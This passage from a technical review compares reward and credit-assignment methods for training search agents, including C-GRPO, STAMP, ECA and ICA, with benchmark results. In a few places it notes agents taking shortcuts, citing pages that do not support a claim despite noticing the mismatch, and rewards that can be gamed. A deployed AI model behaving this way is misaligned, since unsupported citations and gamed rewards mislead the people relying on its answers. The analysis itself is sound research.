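C-GRPO beat GRPO by 1.9 points at the shorter limit, only a little more than the sampling error of the difference, and by 5.9 points at the longer limit, more than three times the sampling error. At the longer limit, the agent also did worse after GRPO than after fine-tuning alone. Averaged over BrowseComp and three other benchmarks, C-GRPO's lead at 128,000 tokens was 6.0 points for the larger model and 8.0 for the smaller one.

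The smaller agent did best on all four benchmarks when the weight was 0.3. On BrowseComp, it scored 14.7% with a weight of 0 (plain GRPO), 13.0% with 0.1, 17.5% with 0.3 and 17.0% with 0.5. Zhang and colleagues report this comparison on the same benchmarks as their main results, so the lead at 0.3 may be somewhat overstated, at least for the smaller model.

The same agent's BrowseComp score also fell to 16.5% without the check on names and to 15.1% without the connection check. According to Zhang and colleagues, the agent in the second case learned to collect entities that fitted single statements but had no connection with its answer.

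### Did the agents stop taking shortcuts?

Early in training, the number of tool calls fell under both methods as the agents learned to stay within the length limit. It then rose steadily under C-GRPO, but under GRPO it rose only slightly before falling again. Zhang and colleagues take this as a sign that the GRPO agents had settled into shortcuts while the C-GRPO agents kept checking.

They also compared the larger agents on BrowseComp questions that all of them had answered correctly, which removes differences in accuracy. On average, these questions had 10.1 statements, of which the fine-tuned agent covered 4.5 with a connected chain of evidence, the GRPO agent 4.0 and the C-GRPO agent 5.2. This supports the claim that GRPO encourages shortcuts, though the effect is modest and the C-GRPO agent was trained on this measure. Even the C-GRPO agent left about half the statements without a connected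 chain.

In the question about the spy, the C-GRPO agent found the right couple and the Australian journalist. Zhang and colleagues present its answer as a full solution, but it doesn't fully support two of the clues. The question says the husband blew his cover to a group of foreign officers, but the page the agent found described an old acquaintance. The agent noted the mismatch in its reasoning and cited the page anyway. The answer also gives no evidence that the couple's daughter pleaded not guilty, though it repeats the claim. Rewarding coverage gives an agent a reason to cite a source for every clue, even when the source doesn't quite fit. A strict judge should catch this. In a check of 164 statements from ten runs, the judge agreed with people on 95.1%.

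The gains from training also extended to report writing. On DeepResearch Bench, where a judge model grades long research reports, the larger agent scored 41.99 after C-GRPO, against 39.30 after GRPO and 37.51 after fine-tuning alone. The grades cover comprehensiveness, insight, instruction following and readability, so they are evidence of fuller reports but provide little evidence of whether the citations support the claims they are attached to.

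### Two later tests

Two other groups have since compared C-GRPO with GRPO, starting from the same 30-billion-parameter base model but training on their own questions. In *STAMP*, which mainly tests a way of crediting the search that found the evidence, C-GRPO lost its earlier lead, scoring 23.6% over three benchmarks against GRPO's 24.1%. The gap is well within sampling error, so C-GRPO did no worse than GRPO. The second comparison is in *EG-GRPO* (Luo, Gao and colleagues, 2026). The table gives the BrowseComp scores at 128,000 tokens, with the number of training updates calculated from the published settings.

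| Test | Questions | Updates | Fine-tuned | GRPO | C-GRPO |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Zhang and colleagues | DeepDive | about 420 | 20.5% | 18.9% | 24.8% |
| *STAMP* | own, from Wikipedia | about 160 | 11.1% | 18.9% | 18.3% |
| Luo and colleagues | own, synthetic | about 145 | 9.3% | 10.3% | 10.4% |

The gap between the first two results is too large for the choice of test questions alone to explain. Random variation in training could explain part of it, since none of the three papers reports repeated runs.

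I'd guess from the table that GRPO had a fault to fix in one test but not in the other.

The outcome reward made Zhang and colleagues' agent worse at the longer limit, whereas in *STAMP* it raised the score from 11.1% to 18.9%. C-GRPO can help only when the correct runs in a group differ in how much of the question they cover. Otherwise, its reward is the same as GRPO's, apart from scale.

The training questions could explain that difference. In *STAMP*, 40% of them have a single hidden entity, so the agent has little to skip. DeepDive may offer more shortcuts. Deng and colleagues compared it and five other open datasets with questions they had designed to resist shortcuts, and the answer appeared latest in their own questions. They found that this also affects training. With the same average number of searches per example, an agent reached 63.9% on BrowseComp after training on their questions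 and 60.7% after training on the others.

Training length could also explain the difference. Zhang and colleagues made more than twice as many updates, at twice the learning rate, and the drop in tool calls they attribute to shortcuts came late in training. The example runs and judge models also differed, and *STAMP* does not report the weight it used for C-GRPO.

Luo and colleagues' results don't fully fit any of this. In their test of a smaller model, tool calls fell sharply under GRPO, much as Zhang and colleagues had seen, yet C-GRPO gained only 0.3 points on BrowseComp. At both model sizes, C-GRPO beat GRPO on four of five benchmarks, and its average gain across all five was 1.3 points for the small model and 1.8 for the large one. The three tests together suggest a small benefit in many settings and a large one only with Zhang and colleagues' recipe. Training on DeepDive and on the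 *STAMP* questions with otherwise identical settings would show how much the data matter, but nobody has published that comparison.

E-GRPO has performed worse. In Zhao and colleagues' own test with a 30-billion-parameter model, it scored 12.9% on BrowseComp, compared with 12.3% for GRPO. It scored about three points lower than GRPO both in *STAMP* and in Zhang and colleagues' test at the shorter limit.

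All these agents are weak by current standards. Deng and colleagues took the base model from all three C-GRPO tests, fine-tuned it on runs by a much stronger agent, and reached 77.2% on BrowseComp without reinforcement learning. It is unknown whether C-GRPO would still help an agent at that level.

### One score for every step

C-GRPO identifies which statements have support but combines these findings into one number for the whole run, so every step still gets the same advantage. Luo and colleagues also make this criticism. In *STAMP*, adding credit for individual searches to C-GRPO raised its overall score from 23.6% to 26.0%, which is some evidence that the problem matters.

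The score also depends only on the final response and the pages it cites, so CaRR, like TRACER, doesn't test whether the agent used that evidence. CaRR doesn't penalize searches either. It encourages more searching, which is useful when an agent stops too early but wasteful when the answer is already well supported.

### Extending the idea to long reports

CaRR can split a question into statements because the question spells out its conditions, but a request for a research report usually doesn't. The common solution is to have a language model write criteria for a good report based on the request, but these criteria may omit important points or require things that no source supports.

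*DEEPRUBRIC* (Zhu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reverses the order and starts with a topic from Wikipedia or a collection of scientific papers. A model builds an evidence tree by dividing the topic into narrower and narrower questions, keeping only those that retrieved documents can answer. The model then writes both the research request and the grading criteria from this tree, so the criteria match the request. A second model checks each pair and revises or discards it. This process produced 9,064 pairs with about seven criteria each.

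The reward is a weighted sum of four scores: criteria (0.5), format (0.2), citations (0.2) and searching enough (0.1). Unlike C-GRPO, it doesn't require a right answer, because a report has no single right answer. It also lacks CaRR's connection check. A high score on one part can make up for a low score on another. With full marks for format and searching, a report that scores 0.8 on the criteria and 0 on citations gets 0.7, the same as one that scores 0.6 on the criteria and 0.5 on citations.

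The resulting 8-billion-parameter agent averaged 68.3 on three report benchmarks, against 68.2 for DR Tulu, a similar agent whose criteria change during training. Reinforcement learning took 750 GPU hours, compared with 9,700 for DR Tulu, but part of that difference comes from faster local search and different hardware. The number of runs, which is a fairer measure, was lower by a factor of 6.8.

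A more direct test kept the requests the same and changed only the criteria. After 75 training steps, the average was 67.1 with criteria from the tree and 64.8 with criteria that a model wrote from the request alone. When that model searched before writing the criteria, the average was 63.3. The tree criteria reached 65.6 without the second model's revisions, so revision accounted for much of their lead over criteria written from the request alone.

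Zhu and colleagues also tested the criteria on 750 reports, each paired with a copy in which they had altered three to five facts. The original scored higher in 93.87% of pairs under the tree criteria and in 86.80% under criteria written after a search. The comparison may have favoured the tree criteria because an agent trained on tree criteria wrote the reports, but the result suggests that criteria tied to specific documents are better for detecting false details.

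## STAMP and ECA: giving credit to the search that found the evidence

Xu, Xu and colleagues, who developed STAMP, counted how many steps in a search agent's runs found evidence that the question required. In runs with a right answer, 83.5% of the steps found none. In runs with a wrong answer, 7.0% of the steps found some. Both the outcome reward and C-GRPO reward all the empty steps in the successful runs and penalize the productive steps in the failed ones.

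Whole runs show a similar pattern. Luo and colleagues sampled eight runs on each of 320 training questions and measured how much of the required evidence each run found. The median was 42% for correct runs and 26% for wrong ones. Correct runs tended to find more of the evidence, but a typical wrong run still found about a quarter of it.

STAMP gives extra credit to the step that first found a piece of evidence. ECA (evidence-based credit assignment), published in November 2026, credits a search when the documents it returns make the right answer more likely.

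### Tracing a cited page back to a search

STAMP requires the evidence to be specified in advance, so Xu and colleagues built each training question from a small graph of entities and their relations. In an invented example that follows one of their templates, a railway and a festival together identify an unnamed town, and the town's location and a neighbouring region then identify the answer. The evidence units are the entities the agent has to name and the relations it has to confirm. A judge model checked the relations beforehand and removed outdated ones, such as an athlete's former team.

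The agent never sees the graph. After each run, the trainer assigns credit in four steps:

1. A program collects up to 15 of the pages that the final response cites.
2. A judge model, GPT-5.1, checks whether the response names each hidden entity correctly and whether a cited page supports it. It then checks the relations against the same pages.
3. For each supporting page, a program finds the earliest step in the run that surfaced it. Xu and colleagues call this first-exposure attribution.
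4. That step earns 0.03 for each evidence unit, up to a limit of 0.10.

A later search that returns the same page earns no credit, so the agent can't gain more by finding it again. A search also earns no credit for evidence that the final response doesn't cite, and a run that ends without a response earns none.

Crediting the step where a page first appears can also reward the wrong search. A page may first appear far down the results of a poor search, and the agent may open it only after a better search brings it up again. *Dr.Credit* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses page visits instead. It gives a visit credit for any new support it adds towards the criteria for a research report, and gives a search credit for listing pages that the agent later opened. A search also gets a little credit for useful snippets from pages the agent never opened. The method needs no reference answer. On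 four research benchmarks, an 8-billion-parameter agent averaged 61.7 with this method and 58.2 with GRPO alone.

### The sign-preserving rule

STAMP uses the credit to adjust the step's advantage, in a way that never changes its sign:

positive advantage: new advantage = old advantage × (1 + credit)

negative advantage: new advantage = old advantage × (1 − credit)

A step that finds two evidence units receives a credit of 0.06. In a good run, its advantage rises from +1 to +1.06. In a bad run, it rises from −1 to −0.94, so training still discourages the step, but slightly less. Four units would receive 0.12, but the cap reduces this to 0.10. Steps without credit keep their original advantage.

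Xu and colleagues decided against adding the credit to the run's total reward because GRPO would then spread the bonus over every step, and because the bonus could change how the runs in a group rank against each other. When every answer is wrong, adding it to the total has the same danger as E-GRPO's partial rewards. Even a bonus of 0.06 for one of eight failed runs would give every step in that run an advantage of +2.65. Under the sign-preserving rule, every step in such a group has an advantage of zero, so the agent learns nothing from questions on which all its attempts fail, however good some of the searches were.

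An adjustment of a few percent can add up across runs. Suppose all eight runs make the same good search, which finds two evidence units, and three of the runs then answer correctly. Under plain GRPO, three pushes of +1.29 and five of −0.77 cancel, as they do for an idle call. STAMP changes the pushes on the good search to about +1.37 and −0.73, for a net push of +0.46. The idle call's net push stays at zero.

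### How much the gain depends on the settings

Xu and colleagues tested STAMP on Qwen3-30B-A3B, which has 30 billion parameters, about 3 billion of them active for each token. They first trained the model to imitate 1,500 runs by a stronger model, then trained it on 2,600 questions, using live web search. All the versions in the table started from the same fine-tuned model and used the same questions and tools. BrowseComp-ZH is a Chinese counterpart of BrowseComp, and xbench-DS is another set of hard search questions.

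| Version | BrowseComp | BrowseComp-ZH | xbench-DS |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GRPO | 18.9% | 30.8% | 70.0% |
| STAMP (0.03 per unit, cap 0.10) | 20.9% | 36.3% | 73.0% |
| 0.01 per unit | 17.8% | 29.4% | 69.0% |
| 0.05 per unit | 19.7% | 33.2% | 70.0% |
| Cap 0.05 | 17.9% | 29.1% | 71.0% |
| Cap 0.15 | 16.3% | 27.7% | 65.0% |
| No cap | 16.3% | 28.7% | 67.0% |
| Credit for every step that meets the evidence | 19.2% | 31.1% | 71.0% |
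| Credit only in runs with a positive advantage | 20.1% | 34.0% | 71.0% |
| Text matching in place of the judge model | 15.6% | 26.6% | 65.0% |

STAMP gained 2.0, 5.5 and 3.0 points over GRPO on the three benchmarks. The sampling errors of these differences are about 1.6, 3.9 and 6.4 points, so none of the gains is large compared with its error. According to *Learning Agentic Policy from Action Guidance* (2026), BrowseComp-ZH has 289 questions and xbench has 100, so the gain on xbench-DS is three questions. Over all three benchmarks together, the gain is 2.6 points and the error is about 1.5.

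The alternative settings raise a more serious doubt about the 2-point gain. With 0.01 per unit, every adjustment is a third of its usual size or a little more, so the result should fall between GRPO and the full method, but on BrowseComp it fell below both. Raising the cap from 0.10 to 0.15 affects only steps that surface four or more units, which are presumably rare, yet it lowered the score by 4.6 points, about three times the sampling error. Either the training is extremely sensitive to a few steps, or two runs with nearly the same settings can differ by several points. If runs vary that much, chance could account for much of the gain.

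Repeating the training with different random seeds would settle this, but Xu and colleagues report no repeated runs. They also compared the settings on the three test benchmarks and describe no separate development set. The published setting scored highest on all three, so part of its lead probably comes from selecting it on the test data.

In the table's other comparisons, crediting only the first exposure beat crediting every exposure by 1.7 points on BrowseComp, and softening the blame in failed runs added 0.8 points. Both differences are also small enough to be noise. Replacing the judge model with text matching lowered the score by 5.3 points, which is less likely to be noise and suggests that credit based on poor checks is worse than no step credit. In a human review of 200 runs, the judge model was right about 96.0% of entities and 97.3% of relations.

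STAMP also helped when added to other rewards, raising E-GRPO's overall score by 1.2 points and improving C-GRPO's too.

### Tests by other groups

Luo and colleagues used STAMP to train models of two sizes on their own questions, then tested them on five benchmarks. The average gain over GRPO was 0.9 points for the 4-billion-parameter model and 2.1 for the 30-billion-parameter model, but on BrowseComp the gains were only 0.6 and 0.5. The smaller model did 2.7 points worse than with GRPO on one version of xbench, while the other nine results improved. STAMP has now beaten its baseline on average in all five published pairs of models, which is fair evidence of a small benefit.

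Their own method, EG-GRPO, also rewards first exposure, but it counts facts anywhere in the tool results, whether or not the final response cites them. A step earns a share of the reward for each required fact it is the first to find. The trainer then compares the step with steps from other runs that had already found the same facts or, when there are too few of those, the same number of facts. This is fairer because the first fact is often easier to find than the last.

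EG-GRPO adds the step score to the run's advantage, so a good search in a failed run can still have a positive advantage. Averaged over the benchmarks, it beat GRPO by 5.0 points with the small model and 3.6 with the large one. It was also less sensitive than STAMP to the weight of the step score. Luo and colleagues tried four weights with the small model, and all four beat GRPO on BrowseComp. However, they too compared the weights on the test benchmarks, and their judge was less accurate than STAMP's, correctly deciding whether a fact had support 91% of the time.

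*Grounded Credit Assignment in Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Turn Search Agents* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports repeated runs of a similar rule. Its method, GCA, treats a search as successful if the results contain the text of the reference answer. GCA raises the advantage of searches up to the first successful one and lowers the advantage of later searches. It also gives less credit to a right answer when the agent could have found evidence for it but did not. As in STAMP, the adjustment never exceeds 10% and never changes the advantage's sign.

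Liu and colleagues found that 38% to 51% of the text the agent wrote while searching for its first result containing the answer came from failed runs, so an outcome reward discourages it. On seven sets of questions about Wikipedia, a 3-billion-parameter model trained with GCA averaged 43.1% over three training runs, with a standard deviation of 0.6 points, compared with 37.4% for the *Search-R1* recipe. A 30-billion-parameter model scored 52.6% with GCA and 46.3% with *Search-R1*. When Liu and colleagues removed the limit on the adjustment, the model's output became increasingly random and training collapsed within 145 updates, which fits STAMP's poor results without a cap.

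These gains are much larger than the variation between seeds, so they are the best evidence that small adjustments of this kind can work. They don't show how much of the improvement comes from crediting good searches, because GCA also changes the credit for later searches and for the answer. The questions are also easier than BrowseComp's, and text matching is less likely to go wrong when a single passage contains the answer.

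### ECA: scoring documents by the answer they make likely

ECA needs no evidence graph and no judge model. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence-Based Credit Assignment for Search-Augmented Language Models*, use the agent's own model to score the documents it has found. After each search, they give a frozen copy of the model the question and all the documents so far, and measure the probability it assigns to the reference answer:

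evidence score = average log-probability per token of the reference answer

If a search raises the score from −8 to −4, the average probability of each token has risen from about 0.03% to 1.8%.

ECA leaves the agent's reasoning and queries out of the scoring prompt, so only new documents can change the score. Earlier methods scored the answer with the whole history of the run in the prompt, so an agent could raise its score by mentioning likely answers in its reasoning, even if its searches had found nothing.

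A useful document doesn't always make the answer more likely immediately. ECA therefore credits each search with all the progress from that search to the end of the run, so an early search shares in the gains from later ones. One test question asks for the location of the country with the code ISO 3166-2:CV. The ECA agent's first search found that the country is Cabo Verde, its second found that Cabo Verde is in the central Atlantic Ocean, and it answered correctly. The agent trained with GRPO sent the first query three times and answered "Cabo Verde".

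If a search also gets credit for later progress, a useless repeat just before a good search would share in the good search's gain. Wang and colleagues prevent this with a novelty gate. If a search returns no new document, the gate removes any positive evidence credit and keeps any negative credit.

The two versions of ECA differ in how they add up the changes in score. ECA-Step limits each change to between −2 and +2 before adding, so that a single document can't dominate the total. ECA-Horizon adds the changes unaltered. Suppose the score starts at −8, and three searches take it to −4, −7 and −7. The changes are +4, −3 and 0, which add up to 1 under ECA-Horizon. ECA-Step limits them to +2, −2 and 0, which add up to 0. Both versions then divide the total by 6, so the first search gets a credit of about 0.17 under ECA-Horizon and 0 under ECA-Step.

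The trainer then compares each total with those of other runs on the same question and multiplies the result by 0.1. It adds this credit, which lies between −0.2 and +0.2, to the outcome advantage. In a group of eight runs with three right answers, a search in a failed run starts with an outcome advantage of −0.77. ECA can raise this to −0.57, whereas STAMP can raise it only to −0.70. If all eight fail, ECA can still give the best searches up to +0.2, while STAMP gives them nothing.

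ECA's score doesn't establish support in the sense of the first section, because a page that mentions the right name in another context may also make the answer more likely. The score also doesn't show that the agent used the document, because the model reads the document in a separate prompt, outside the run.

### ECA's results

Wang and colleagues trained two small models on 8,192 questions, allowing at most three searches of a fixed copy of Wikipedia per run. They chose the settings and the final version of each model on separate development questions, which avoids STAMP's selection problem. The table shows exact-match accuracy averaged over the seven benchmarks that Liu and colleagues also used. RLOO, another algorithm that trains on outcomes, compares each run with the average of the others.

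| Training | 3 billion parameters | 7 billion parameters |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 21.75% | 29.93% |
| GRPO | 37.19% | 37.82% |
| RLOO | 35.43% | 40.56% |
| ECA-Step | 38.05% | 41.65% |
| ECA-Horizon | 38.22% | 42.62% |

The average gives Bamboogle, the smallest benchmark (125 questions), the same weight as PopQA (14,267 questions), so a few answers on Bamboogle can shift the average noticeably. Three more correct answers there account for 0.34 points of ECA-Step's 0.86-point lead with the smaller model. If every question counts equally, ECA-Horizon leads GRPO by about 1.1 points with that model, more than three times the sampling error.

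The larger model's gain of 4.80 points probably overstates the benefit of ECA-Horizon. That model was 8 points ahead of the smaller one before training but only 0.6 points ahead after GRPO, so GRPO seems to have performed unusually badly in that run. ECA-Horizon's 2.06-point lead over RLOO is a more cautious estimate.

On a separate set of 816 questions about news articles, the smaller model scored 84.7% with ECA-Step, 82.5% with ECA-Horizon, 83.5% with RLOO and 80.0% with GRPO. ECA did not reduce the number of searches, since every trained agent used all three. However, the smaller model repeated its queries less often with ECA than with GRPO.

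### Which words should receive the credit

Before each search, the agent writes some reasoning about what it needs to find, and then the query. ECA applies the evidence credit to both. Wang and colleagues also tried other placements with the smaller model and ECA-Step:

| Where the evidence credit goes | Exact match |
| --- | --- |
| Nowhere (outcome reward only) | 37.19% |
| The reasoning and the query | 38.05% |
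| The query alone | 35.27% |
| The whole run | 36.42% |

Only one of the three placements beat the outcome reward. Wang and colleagues explain that the agent decides in its reasoning what to look for, so credit for the query alone doesn't reach that decision. Credit for the whole run reaches text unrelated to the search, including the final answer. The whole-run version also dropped the novelty gate and used only the first search's credit, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of placement.

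These results come from single training runs, but Liu and colleagues' three runs on the same model and benchmarks give a rough estimate of the variation between runs. With a standard deviation of 0.6 points per run, two runs of the same recipe would typically differ by up to 0.8 points. The 2.78-point gap between the reasoning-and-query version and the query-only version is much larger than that, but ECA-Step's lead over the outcome reward is not much larger.

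Normalisation mattered almost as much as placement. ECA splits the eight runs into two halves and compares each run with the average of the other half, so that an unusually good search doesn't raise its own baseline. When Wang and colleagues used the whole group instead, accuracy fell to 36.01%, also below the result with the outcome reward alone. As with STAMP, reasonable variants of the method did worse than giving no step credit.

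In *Beyond Outcome Rewards*, Huang, Hou and colleagues (2026) gave the credit for finding evidence only to the search query. They built 14,000 questions with known supporting passages and credited each search for the new ones it found. They measured F1, here the word overlap between the agent's answer and the reference, averaged over 3,197 test questions. A 4-billion-parameter model scored 51.25 with the outcome reward alone, 52.64 when a bonus for the passages was added to the run's total reward, and 54.34 when the credit went to the query of the search that found them.

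They then shuffled the credits between runs of the same question, so that a search often received another search's credit. The score fell to 52.22. Since the credits themselves were the same, this drop is the most direct evidence that step credit works because it reaches the right search.

The two studies' results conflict on whether crediting the query alone helps or harms. The studies used different models, measures of evidence and strengths of credit, and Huang and colleagues did not test crediting the reasoning as well. Crediting the search that found the evidence has good support, but it is still unclear which of its words should get the credit.

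### Learning from failed runs

ECA's main attraction is that it can learn from groups in which every run fails. There were 3,285 such groups when the smaller model was trained with ECA-Horizon, and 97.8% of them produced some evidence credit. The query-only version had a signal in 98.0% of its failed groups but still performed worse than GRPO, so a signal alone doesn't guarantee an improvement over GRPO.

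Huang and colleagues removed the evidence credit from groups whose runs all had the same answer score, where GRPO has nothing to learn from, and F1 fell by only 0.32 points. When they kept the credit only in those groups, F1 fell by 2.27 points. Both changes also reduce the total amount of credit, but most of the benefit seems to come from groups where the outcome reward already works. STAMP's lack of credit in failed groups may therefore be a smaller loss than it looks, although removing the credit from tied groups lowered F1 by 1.44 points with a simpler signal that checks only whether the results contain the answer.

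*CREDO* (Leng, Wen and colleagues, 2026), another method from November 2026, credits useful work in failed runs without a judge model. It trains an agent to answer questions about dated events, such as who last visited a country before a certain meeting. The agent retrieves facts, selects some of them and then answers. CREDO scores retrieval by how many of the reference answer's words appear in the best retrieved line, and selection by how well the agent keeps that line. It gives positive credit to runs that beat the others at either step. When the agent has kept useful facts, it also moves a small part of the outcome signal from searching to reasoning and answering. In the first stage of training, this produced credit in 564 of the 1,473 groups where every answer was wrong. The trained agent answered 412 of 500 test questions correctly, against 385 with GRPO, and the 95% interval for the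 difference is 2.2 to 8.8 percentage points. Leng and colleagues admit that word overlap does not prove support. When they changed the date or the relation in the evidence for 40 examples but kept the words of the answer, all 40 still earned a positive score. Credit for facts about the wrong year is a considerable weakness in a method for questions about time.

*ABSeeker* (2026) goes further by scoring every step of both failed and successful runs. It works backwards from the verified answer to recover the clues that lead to it, then scores each step for its contribution or error.

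All these methods reward finding evidence, and that seems to be what they improve. On 1,200 development questions, Huang and colleagues' agent found an average of 32.0% of the required evidence, while an agent trained on outcomes alone found 27.5% with almost the same number of searches. When the two agents had found the same share of the evidence, their answers were about equally good.

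## ICA: estimating which web pages mattered by comparing successful and failed runs

STAMP needs training questions built around known evidence, and ECA has to run the model again after every search. Information-Aware Credit Assignment (ICA) needs to know only which web pages each run obtained and whether its answer was right. It gives credit to the turns that obtained pages associated with success. The agent doesn't have to cite anything. ICA uses a judge model to grade the final answers, but not to decide what a page supports. Pang, Feng and colleagues introduced the method in *ICA* in February 2026 and later changed both the reward and the training data. This section describes the revised version.

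### Scoring a page

ICA scores a page by comparing two groups of runs on the same question:

page score = success rate of runs that obtained the page − success rate of runs that did not

Suppose an agent makes eight runs and four are right. Page A appears in three right runs and one wrong one, so the success rate is 0.75 with the page and 0.25 without it, and the score is 0.5. The table adds four more invented pages from the same eight runs.

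| Page | Right runs with it | Wrong runs with it | Success rate with it | Success rate without it | Score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 3 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| B | 2 | 2 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| C | 1 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.43 | 0.57 |
| D | 4 | 4 | 0.50 | no such runs | none |
| E | 0 | 3 | 0 | 0.80 | −0.80 |

The trainer ranks the pages by score and keeps the top 10% as high-value pages.

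Pages C and D show two weaknesses of the formula. Only one run found page C, and because that run was right, the page outranks page A. On the open web, many pages will appear in just one run, and each such page would score 0.57 if its run was right, whether or not the page was useful. Requiring a minimum number of runs per page would reduce this problem. Page D has no score because every run obtained it, although it may have been essential to all four right answers.

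Small groups also produce high scores by chance. If a useless page turns up at random in four of these eight runs, it will score 0.5 or more about 24% of the time. With dozens of pages per question, a few useless ones will probably rank near the top.

When all eight runs are right, or all are wrong, the two success rates are equal and every page that can be scored gets zero. *Information Gain-Based Policy Optimization* uses the term "advantage collapse" for the same problem with outcome rewards. ECA can still give credit in such groups.

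### From page scores to advantages

The trainer turns the ranking into a training signal in four steps:

1. A turn that uses a tool earns 1 if it returns at least one high-value page, and 0 otherwise.
2. The trainer normalises these rewards across the group, comparing searches only with searches and page openings only with page openings.
3. The final turn, in which the agent answers, gets its advantage from the outcome reward instead.
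4. Every token in a turn gets that turn's advantage. The update uses GSPO, a variant of GRPO that limits how far the model can move on a whole stretch of text at once, and not token by token.

Suppose the eight runs contain 40 turns that open a page, and eight of those turns open a high-value page. The mean reward is 0.2 and the standard deviation is 0.4, so the normalised reward is +2.0 for those eight turns and −0.5 for the other 32.

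The outcome therefore affects tool turns only through the page ranking. A turn that opens a high-value page gets +2.0 whether the run succeeds or fails, whereas STAMP would only reduce the penalty in a failed run. A needless page opening gets −0.5 even when the answer is right, which neither GRPO nor TRACER can guarantee. These values sum to zero across the group's page openings, so training steers the agent towards better pages but doesn't directly encourage it to open fewer.

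The published pseudocode doesn't check whether the agent already had a page, so an agent that opens the same high-value page twice would earn the reward twice. The first version discounted repeats.

### A smaller penalty for longer failures

A right answer earns 1. A wrong answer earns a negative reward that shrinks as the run gets longer:

reward for a wrong answer = −1 + √(length of the run / maximum length)

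A failed run that uses 25% of the available length gets −0.5, and one that uses 81% gets −0.1. In a group with four correct runs, two failures at 25% and two at 81%, the answer turn gets about +0.98 in the correct runs, −1.28 in the shorter failures and −0.68 in the longer ones.

This is the opposite of penalizing an agent for its tool calls. Pang and colleagues call the reward "budget-aware", and they chose hard training questions to encourage exploration over many turns. With a flat penalty, an agent that searched thoroughly and failed would score no better than one that guessed after two searches. The softer penalty applies only to the answer turn, so it mainly discourages giving a wrong answer early.

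When every run fails, it can make a wrong answer more likely only because that answer came late. For example, if seven runs use 25% of the length and one uses 81%, the normalised advantage of the longest run's answer turn is +2.65. An agent trained this way may learn to use up its budget before guessing. Capping the advantage of wrong answers at zero would prevent this.

### Why the pages are screenshots

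ICA's agent reads web pages as images. A program opens the page in a browser, scrolls through it to load everything, and removes cookie banners and pop-ups. It captures up to 20,000 pixels of the page's height, cuts the image into slightly overlapping slices, and shrinks each slice to 70% of its size.

The first reason is that comparing runs only makes sense if the same page provides the same evidence in each. Many text tools return a summary, or the passages that best fit the agent's current goal, so two runs that open the same page may read different things. Neither a screenshot nor the full text of a page depends on the query, so this is an argument against summaries and selected passages more than against text.

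Screenshots also preserve tables, pictures and layout, and can represent a long page in fewer tokens than its text. In the revised version, Pang and colleagues fine-tuned agents on example runs and compared the two formats. On xbench-DS, accuracy was 55.0% with text and 66.0% with screenshots. On a subset of BrowseComp, accuracy was 11.0% with text and 18.0% with screenshots, and the share of runs that overflowed the model's context fell from 36% to zero.

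The overflow could account for the whole gain on BrowseComp. If every overflowing run failed, the text agent's 11 correct answers per 100 questions all came from the 64 runs that didn't overflow. That is 17%, almost the same as the screenshot agent's 18%, though the comparison is inexact because the overflowing runs were probably on harder questions. The first version used a text tool that selected the best passages and kept them to about 2,000 tokens. Against that tool, the 8-billion-parameter agent gained nothing from screenshots on BrowseComp, 2.4 points on GAIA and 5.0 on xbench-DS. GAIA is a set of multi-step assistant tasks, and Pang and colleagues used the 103 that need only text.

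The benefit therefore seems to come mainly from using fewer tokens and partly from layout. However, a program can no longer check a quotation by string search, the way TRACER's verifier does.

### ICA against an outcome reward

To isolate the effect of the credit rule, Pang and colleagues used screenshots in both setups and trained with either an outcome reward or ICA. In the revised version, the 8-billion-parameter agent scored 60.2% on GAIA with the outcome reward and 69.9% with ICA, a difference of ten questions. The first version reported the same scores for an agent of the same size. Seal-0 contains questions for which web searches return conflicting or unhelpful results.

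| Benchmark | Fine-tuned only | Outcome reward | ICA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BrowseComp, 100 questions | 6.0% | 7.0% | 13.0% |
| GAIA | 49.5% | 51.7% | 57.3% |
| xbench-DS | 44.0% | 54.0% | 59.0% |
| Seal-0 | 19.1% | 20.7% | 22.5% |

With a 30-billion-parameter model, ICA gained 4 points over the outcome reward on the BrowseComp questions and 9 on xbench-DS.

All these tests are small. The ten-question gain on GAIA is about 1.5 times its sampling error, and the combined gain over the four benchmarks in the table is about 1.4 times. The first version gives two GAIA scores for the smaller ICA agent, 57.3% in this comparison and 61.2% in the main results, so a gap of four points can arise without any change of method. In the revised version, the smaller agent answered 86.4% of the GAIA questions correctly in at least one of four attempts, far above its score for a single attempt, so its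 result on many questions can change from one attempt to the next. The differences all favor ICA, across two model sizes and two versions of the rule, which is moderate evidence that it helps.

Training with the revised method also took much less compute. The smaller model needed 443 GPU hours for 50 steps on about 400 questions, compared with 1,536 GPU hours for 125 steps on 7,500 questions before. Its better GAIA score can't all be due to the new rule, because the score with the outcome reward also rose, from 51.7% to 60.2%. The new version used different example runs for fine-tuning, which probably explains much of that rise.

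The larger agent in the first version scored lower than C-GRPO on the full BrowseComp (17.1% against the 24.8% that Zhang and colleagues reported), but higher on GAIA (65.0% against 56.3%) and xbench-DS (75.0% against 57.7%). The agents differed in their base models, their example runs and the form in which they read pages, so these scores are weak evidence of how the two credit rules compare.

### Do the top-ranked pages contain the answer?

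Pang and colleagues also tested the ranking directly by keeping only part of the evidence from a run and measuring how often the resulting answer was correct. Answers were correct 71.0% of the time with the top-ranked evidence, 58.2% with a random selection of the same size, and 50.2% with the bottom-ranked evidence. These figures are averages across tests that kept 10%, 15% and 20% of the evidence.

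The averages hide a large difference between short and long runs:

| Steps in the run | Top-ranked | Random | Bottom-ranked |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0–19 | 74.7% | 70.3% | 64.7% |
| 20–39 | 68.7% | 57.7% | 51.0% |
| 40–59 | 67.3% | 57.3% | 41.0% |
| 60–79 | 72.6% | 56.9% | 48.0% |
| 80–99 | 72.2% | 48.6% | 46.5% |

In runs of fewer than 20 steps, the top-ranked evidence was only 4 points better than a random selection. In the longest runs it was almost 24 points better, although the percentages suggest that there were only about two dozen such runs. The ranking is therefore most useful in the longest runs, where an outcome reward is least informative, and this is the best support for ICA in these experiments.

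Given the bottom-ranked evidence, the model still answered correctly half the time. Either many low-ranked pages also contained the answer, or the model could often answer without evidence. A test with no evidence would distinguish between these explanations, but the published comparison doesn't include one.

### Association and cause

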